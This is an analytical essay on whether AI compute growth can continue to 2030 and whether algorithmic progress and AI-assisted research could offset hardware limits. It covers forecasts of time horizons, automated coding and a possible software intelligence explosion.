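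These are all delays in compute, and capability may be delayed by less. Suppose compute growth falls from 5-fold to 2-fold a year. If algorithms still improve 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 6-fold a year. But researchers also need chips to test new algorithms, so slower compute growth could slow algorithmic progress too. The last row of this table covers the case where algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion.

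| Case | Growth in effective compute | Years for a factor of 10 | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5×, algorithms 3× | 15× | 0.9 | 7 months |
| Compute 2×, algorithms still 3× | 6× | 1.3 | 10 months |
| Compute 2×, algorithms 1.6× | 3.2× | 2.0 | 16 months |

### Whether growth can continue to 2030

Predictions of an early slowdown have failed before. After the large models of 2020, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that high costs and limited chip supply would soon slow compute growth, and that the slowdown might already have begun. But training compute for leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

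The most detailed study of these limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from 2024. It estimated how much of each resource a single developer could obtain by 2030, assuming training runs of two to nine months.

| Resource | Expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
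| Chips for one run | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | current GPU systems | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030 and that power would be the first limit, followed by chips. It estimated the power by scaling up from the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit numbers by a factor of two and longer training by a factor of three, leaving about 6 GW.

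Chips have improved faster than that calculation assumed. At 3 kilowatts, plus 20% for cooling and power conversion, a Rubin GPU does about eight times as many 8-bit operations per watt as an H100 does 16-bit operations. Epoch AI had expected this gain by 2030. The saving depends on 8-bit training reaching the same utilization. At half the utilization, the run would need 11 GW.

Chip output is also growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If those shipments grew 2.5-fold a year, TPUs alone would add the equivalent of about 470 million H100s by the end of 2030. But makers of high-bandwidth memory would have to keep pace, and their new factories will come into use slowly.

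Power is harder to judge. The largest single site on Epoch AI's list is due to have a little over 2 GW in 2028, well short of 6 GW. A developer could combine several sites or build larger ones. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so construction of sites for a run in 2030 needs to start by about 2028.

The 2024 study left out whether companies would want to spend the money. Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, again found continued growth feasible. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

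### How slower compute changes the length of tasks

Whitfill and colleagues built the most direct model of what happens to capability if compute growth slows. They treat the time horizon as a function of effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A measures how good the algorithms are. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

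Here β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments also keep a fixed share of a company's research computing, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of that computing, so halving one halves the other.

The proportional relation requires the horizon to follow a power law in training compute when algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but were trained with nearly the same methods. After they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its training compute, a single slope explained 95% of the variation within each family and test. The curve flattened somewhat for the largest models.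 Whitfill and colleagues consider the result consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two families.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which imply slower growth from about 2028. It predicts a one-month horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after growth slows.

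Including the flattening in the model lengthens the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Including human researchers in the model has little effect. If compute growth halves while staff growth continues, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

Recent progress fits the model less well. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the horizon has doubled about every four months during the recent period of heavy reinforcement learning. If horizon growth were proportional to compute growth, compute would have grown faster too. But OpenAI's spending on research computing rose only from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. With each dollar buying 1.49 times as much computing as the year before, the 2025 spending would buy about 2.7 times as much in total.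 That is slower than the roughly 3.3-fold annual growth that accompanied the seven-month doubling. One year of projected spending can't refute the model, but it suggests that a new training method can outweigh a change in compute growth for a while.

### Forecasts of automated programming

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also extends METR's time-horizon trend, but allows its growth rate to change. The trend slows if computing or staff grows more slowly, and speeds up if AI accelerates research or if each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. The first milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading developer's entire programming staff.

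With parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the December 2025 model gives a median of late 2030. He moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He gives a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085.

The group's previous model, from April 2025, put a slightly more demanding milestone about five years earlier. The group attributes about one year of the change to slower projected growth in computing and staff, another year to including the compute that experiments need, about two years to weaker effects from AI-assisted research, and the remaining year to other parameters.

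The shape of the time-horizon curve matters more than any of these. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, prefers a curve in which each doubling is easier than the last. His version reaches the Automated Coder five years later, in 2034, if the curve is a plain exponential instead. But an exponential with the recent four-month doubling time gives 2030. Time-horizon data can't yet show which curve is right, so the forecast would be uncertain by several years even if future compute were known exactly.

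Slower compute growth affects the late end of the forecast most. AI Futures Project expects compute and staff to grow more slowly in later years, so if the milestone needs much more effective compute than expected, the extra progress has to come in those slower years.

Faster growth in compute can bring a forecast forward by years. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which starts from the computing requirements of a brain, originally gave 2040 for human-level AI. AI Futures Project reports that updating the model with the faster growth in compute and algorithms since then gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE gives 2034 with its median settings. GATE also includes a loop in which AI automates tasks, automation speeds up economic growth, and investors put part of the proceeds into more computing.

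### Reasons to expect slower progress from 2027

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that extra reinforcement learning improves models less than earlier scaling did. In his analysis, most of its gains come from letting models think for longer, which requires more computation every time someone uses the model. He adds that the growth of pre-training, the initial training on existing text and other data, has stalled, so less progress will come from scaling up training.

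In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He estimates that developers can increase the compute used for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matches that used for pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Test scores may also keep rising because developers spend more on each answer, a cost that many tests ignore. The steady rise of Epoch AI's capability index through 2026 is consistent with his forecast but doesn't test whether progress will slow from 2027.

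*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that progress would stay fast even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. Algorithms would still improve about threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold a year, so effective compute would rise tenfold every 1.6 years.

That reply assumes algorithms keep improving at the same pace while experiments grow far more slowly. If algorithmic progress instead slows in proportion to the growth in experiments, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms would improve only 1.26-fold a year when compute grows 1.4-fold. A tenfold gain in effective compute would then take about four years. So the disagreement is mainly about whether researchers can keep finding better methods without much more computing power.

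### One large model or many copies

The limits on links and latency apply to a single training run. Copies of a finished model can work at different sites, and a company can add copies whenever it gets more chips, memory and power.

The cluster that trains a model can also run many copies of it. Under the Chinchilla rule, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP produces a model with 2.9 trillion parameters. If training takes three months at 40% utilization, and the same chips then generate text at 15% utilization, they produce about 8 million tokens per second. That is enough for roughly 137,000 copies at 60 tokens per second each, assuming the copies' key-value caches fit in memory. Even if training were limited, a developer could therefore still gain by running more copies.

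FLOP are a poor measure of the capacity to run copies of an AI model. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a forecast based only on FLOP would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity. Despite this growth, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

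Memory also affects how large a model is worth training. Nesov assumes that users want about 80 tokens per second and that predicting several tokens at once triples the speed, so each pass through the model can take up to 37.5 milliseconds. If parameters fill half the memory of each Vera Rubin rack, a pass through four racks takes about 33 milliseconds, and a pass through five takes too long. Four racks can then hold about 83 trillion 4-bit parameters.

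Nesov expects memory to stop being the main limit on model size by 2028, when racks could hold more parameters than developers have the compute to train. Data would then be a problem, because his 2028 model would need 4.5 times as much unique training data as he expects to be available. His estimates of model size depend on how much data each parameter needs, and one reader commenting on them cites research suggesting that very large runs should use more data and fewer parameters than Nesov assumes.

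### When spending or a pause is the limit

A company's total computing power is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

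OpenAI could therefore have made its largest run several times as large by moving money from experiments to final training. It could also choose a smaller run. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, probably because market pressure led OpenAI to release it sooner instead of working on a larger run. No hardware limit forced the size of either model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people saw GPT-4.5 as a disappointment, which added to doubts about larger pre-training runs.

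Continuing the trend will require much more money. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, Grok 4's training compute would cost about $700 million. If the cost rises 3.5-fold a year, a run in mid-2030 would cost about $370 billion. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. The 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run in Epoch AI's 2024 study would cost only about $31 billion in late 2030 if chip performance per dollar keeps rising 1.49-fold a year.

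A government or company could also pause training for reasons unrelated to cost. If training runs grow 5-fold a year, a six-month pause makes the next run 2.2 times smaller than it would have been on that date. If chip production continues during the pause, a developer can later use the accumulated chips to make up some of the difference. If the pause also stops investment in chips and power plants, the delay can outlast the pause.

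## Whether better software can make up for missing hardware

If the supply of chips, memory or power stopped growing, developers could still improve their algorithms and training data. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a fixed stock of hardware could do the work of ten times as much hardware after about two years. Researchers disagree about whether progress would continue at that rate without more compute for experiments. AI systems already do part of the research, and if they could do nearly all of it, a company could multiply its research labor without hiring more people.

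Forecasters call the extreme case a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without any new hardware.

### How fast software improves

Analysts estimate algorithmic progress from how much less training compute later models need for the same performance. The usual reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that the compute needed for initial training fell threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, guesses in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the compute needed for all stages of training together falls tenfold a year.

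Other estimates are much further apart. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly later models matched earlier ones with less compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests individual improvements in small training runs. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest figure, with the model's size and the amount of data held fixed.

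| Source | Gain per year | Stated range | Years for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | — | 4.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | — | 3.1 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 1.0 |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | — | 0.6 to 0.8 |

The estimates differ partly because they use different methods. One method is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it, which leaves few data points. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 244 million. The other method is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems, but researchers who do this usually assume that all companies have equally good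 software at any given time. Ho accepts that this assumption could have made his 2024 growth rate as much as nine times too high.

The estimates also mix different kinds of progress. At tenfold a year, training would have become about a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better data explain much of the gain. Some of the gain comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, but a developer short of hardware couldn't rely on it to produce a model better than its best one.

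### How much of the gain depended on scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that most individual improvements were small. They removed one feature at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would give a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

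The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending both curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the team estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with Transformers
- 3.7-fold from adopting the Chinchilla rule
- 2.6-fold from everything else

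The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress over about a decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware.

This result depends on extrapolating a curve by about five orders of magnitude, because the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP. The experiments also left out data quality and reinforcement learning, which have driven much of the recent progress. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

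If the result holds, algorithmic progress would slow after a hardware stall but not stop. A new design that suits large runs would still bring a big gain, because today's clusters are already large. But the gain would stay the same size, because runs would no longer get bigger each year, and researchers would have to find another new design to make further progress.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that researchers have found methods for large runs because companies kept building larger clusters. If compute stayed fixed, researchers would be rewarded for finding methods that use it better, so they might look for different designs.

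### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with this formula:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the speed of algorithmic progress, K is compute for research and L is research labour, human or AI. The weight a measures the importance of compute, and r measures how easily labour can replace it.

When r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Even unlimited labour then leaves a maximum speed of

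Y = a^(1/r) × K

The table starts with K = L = 1 and a = 0.5, so the starting speed is 1. Compute stays fixed while labour grows.

| r | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.6× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 10× | 24× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 3.0× | 18× | 109× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 3.2× | 32× | 1,000× | no limit |

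With ten times the labour, the speeds differ by less than a factor of two, so the first gains from AI researchers will be weak evidence of where the ceiling is.

The ceiling applies to the speed of progress. Software could keep improving at the maximum speed if new ideas stayed equally easy to find, but they usually get harder. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, allow for this with an equation of the same form as the time-horizon model's, but with Y in place of experimental compute:

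rate of change of A = θ × A^φ × Y^λ

As before, A is the quality of the algorithms and λ sets how much extra effort helps. θ is a constant, and φ is above 1 only if new ideas get easier to find. If r is negative, Y is bounded, and explosive growth requires φ to be above 1. But if φ were above 1, a constant human staff could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If r is positive, it is enough for φ + λ to exceed 1, which they consider possible.

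### Estimates from company data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek can substitute computing for staff. Their data run from 2014 to 2024 but contain only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, and a company that can easily replace staff with computing should respond by buying much more computing per employee. The strength of this response is the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − r). If σ is below 1, r is negative and there is a ceiling.

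When they measured research compute in FLOP, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) was 2.58, so labour could replace compute without limit. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

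The results conflict because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If computing got cheaper, that growing share suggests it is replacing labour, but if computing got more expensive, it suggests labour can't replace it.

Neither figure is reliable. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always one third of training compute. This fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, which the second version depends on measuring. The first version is sensitive to how they calculate the price of compute, and with one alternative method σ falls to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their alternative tests qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold and implies a ceiling of around 300-fold if a is 0.5.

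The ceiling also depends on the weight a. In a reply under *Estimating the substitutability between compute and cognitive labor*, an online version of the study, one author cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If the company divided its money efficiently, the weight a was about 0.59, which lowers the ceiling at r = −0.2 from 32-fold to 14-fold.

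Limited compute can also prevent an explosion without setting a hard ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers the case r = 0 with a weight of about two thirds on compute. Labour then has a weight of only about one third, which cuts the return on extra AI researchers by about two thirds, to below the level needed for acceleration. The paper proposes randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams, which would provide much better evidence than company accounts.

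### Whether experiments can get smaller

Those who expect compute to limit progress point out that small experiments can mislead. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on improvements that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Small experiments can also hide good ideas. Training a model to reason would probably have seemed a waste of time with GPT-2, and researchers discovered its value only with much larger models. If the best ideas can be recognized only in large runs, fixed hardware will limit how quickly even cleverer researchers can find them.

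Phil Trammell argues, in a report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of AI researchers.

Tom Davidson gives the most detailed reply in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and extrapolate from smaller runs. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments with the same hardware. It is also enough for one route to better AI to avoid large experiments. If new architectures need them, AI researchers could work on data or on the software that lets a finished model use tools.

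Davidson also distrusts estimates of r from other industries, which he says range from −1.2 to −0.15. They come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. They also reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Over longer periods, businesses reorganise to use more of whichever input is plentiful, which brings r closer to zero. He thinks r is most likely between −0.2 and 0 for AI research.

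His best historical argument is that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though the world can run fewer frontier-sized experiments than it once could. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. But given Gundlach and colleagues' result, larger runs may have produced much of the measured progress by themselves, which could explain why it hasn't slowed.

Replacing experiments with pure thought looks hopeless. Davidson mentions the extreme case of AIs simulating a neural network by reasoning through its arithmetic, though he doesn't consider it practical. Even if a trillion-parameter model could answer a multiplication in one token, generating that token would take about 2 trillion times as much arithmetic as doing the multiplication directly on the chip.

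The two sides' forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. Ho, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, puts the chance of a similar jump at about 15%. A smaller acceleration would still matter. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* finds in simulations with fixed compute that AI progress could easily average more than three times its recent pace over a year.

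### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues worked out how much AI must help research for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research, or how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. They set it to 1, because both have grown about threefold a year.
2. The gain in research effort from each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index, which is largely unknown.
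3. The gain in capability from better algorithms. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index.

The product exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. The estimate of the actual figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when it was still doubtful that AI helped engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded.

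By this estimate, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself. A 1% improvement in algorithms leads to another 0.56%, then 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. AI would more than double the effect of other sources of progress, but the loop would fade without them.

The estimated 9% is not safely below the threshold, which depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still grows threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%. At Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1-fold, it rises to 23%. The 9% is probably too high, since it rests on engineers' own impressions and covers only engineering tasks. But it is also an average over more than a year in which the benefit was growing, so it may understate the current benefit. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call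 the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Other evidence shows that AI now does more of the work at the laboratories. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of research. Epoch AI looked instead for unusually demanding contributions to OpenAI's Codex programming tool, and found them on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months, so AI labour takes some chips away from experiments.

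Results from AI agents working alone are less impressive. METR asked six models to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human volunteers had already made training 33 times as fast, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports an uncertain estimate of about $2,500 in labour for each further 1% improvement. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. A better model might find harder improvements, but running the same one for longer doesn't help much.

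Outsiders can check little of what happens inside the companies. According to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative when it assessed the acceleration at the company in October 2026. Even fast progress wouldn't prove that the loop sustains itself. In the model presented in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), more productive research speeds up progress without making it self-amplifying.

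### Faster chip design

AI could also help relax the hardware limits by designing better chips, which get more computing from the same wafers and electricity. Conventional circuits are probably still far from their efficiency limit. But faster design would shorten only part of the process of producing a new chip. Suppose a new accelerator takes two years to design and one year to manufacture, test and install. If AI made design ten times as fast, the whole cycle would shrink from 3 years to 1.2, so new chips would arrive only 2.5 times as often.

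The remaining time is hard to shorten. Advanced wafers spend months in the factory, and a design mistake can require a new batch. AI could find more mistakes before production, but producing more memory still requires new factories, which take years to build.

Data centres are somewhat quicker to build, at about two years for a gigawatt site. Epoch AI predicts, in posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, that no site will have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Local opposition can add delays, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled after such opposition in the first three months of 2026. Developers can avoid some construction by putting new chips into existing buildings.

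A software explosion that lasted less than a year would therefore have to run almost entirely on chips that already existed or were in production when it began. Over several years, more capable AI could earn the money for new factories and sites. If r is negative, the speed of research would then depend on how quickly companies could build those factories and sites, because the ceiling rises only in proportion to compute.
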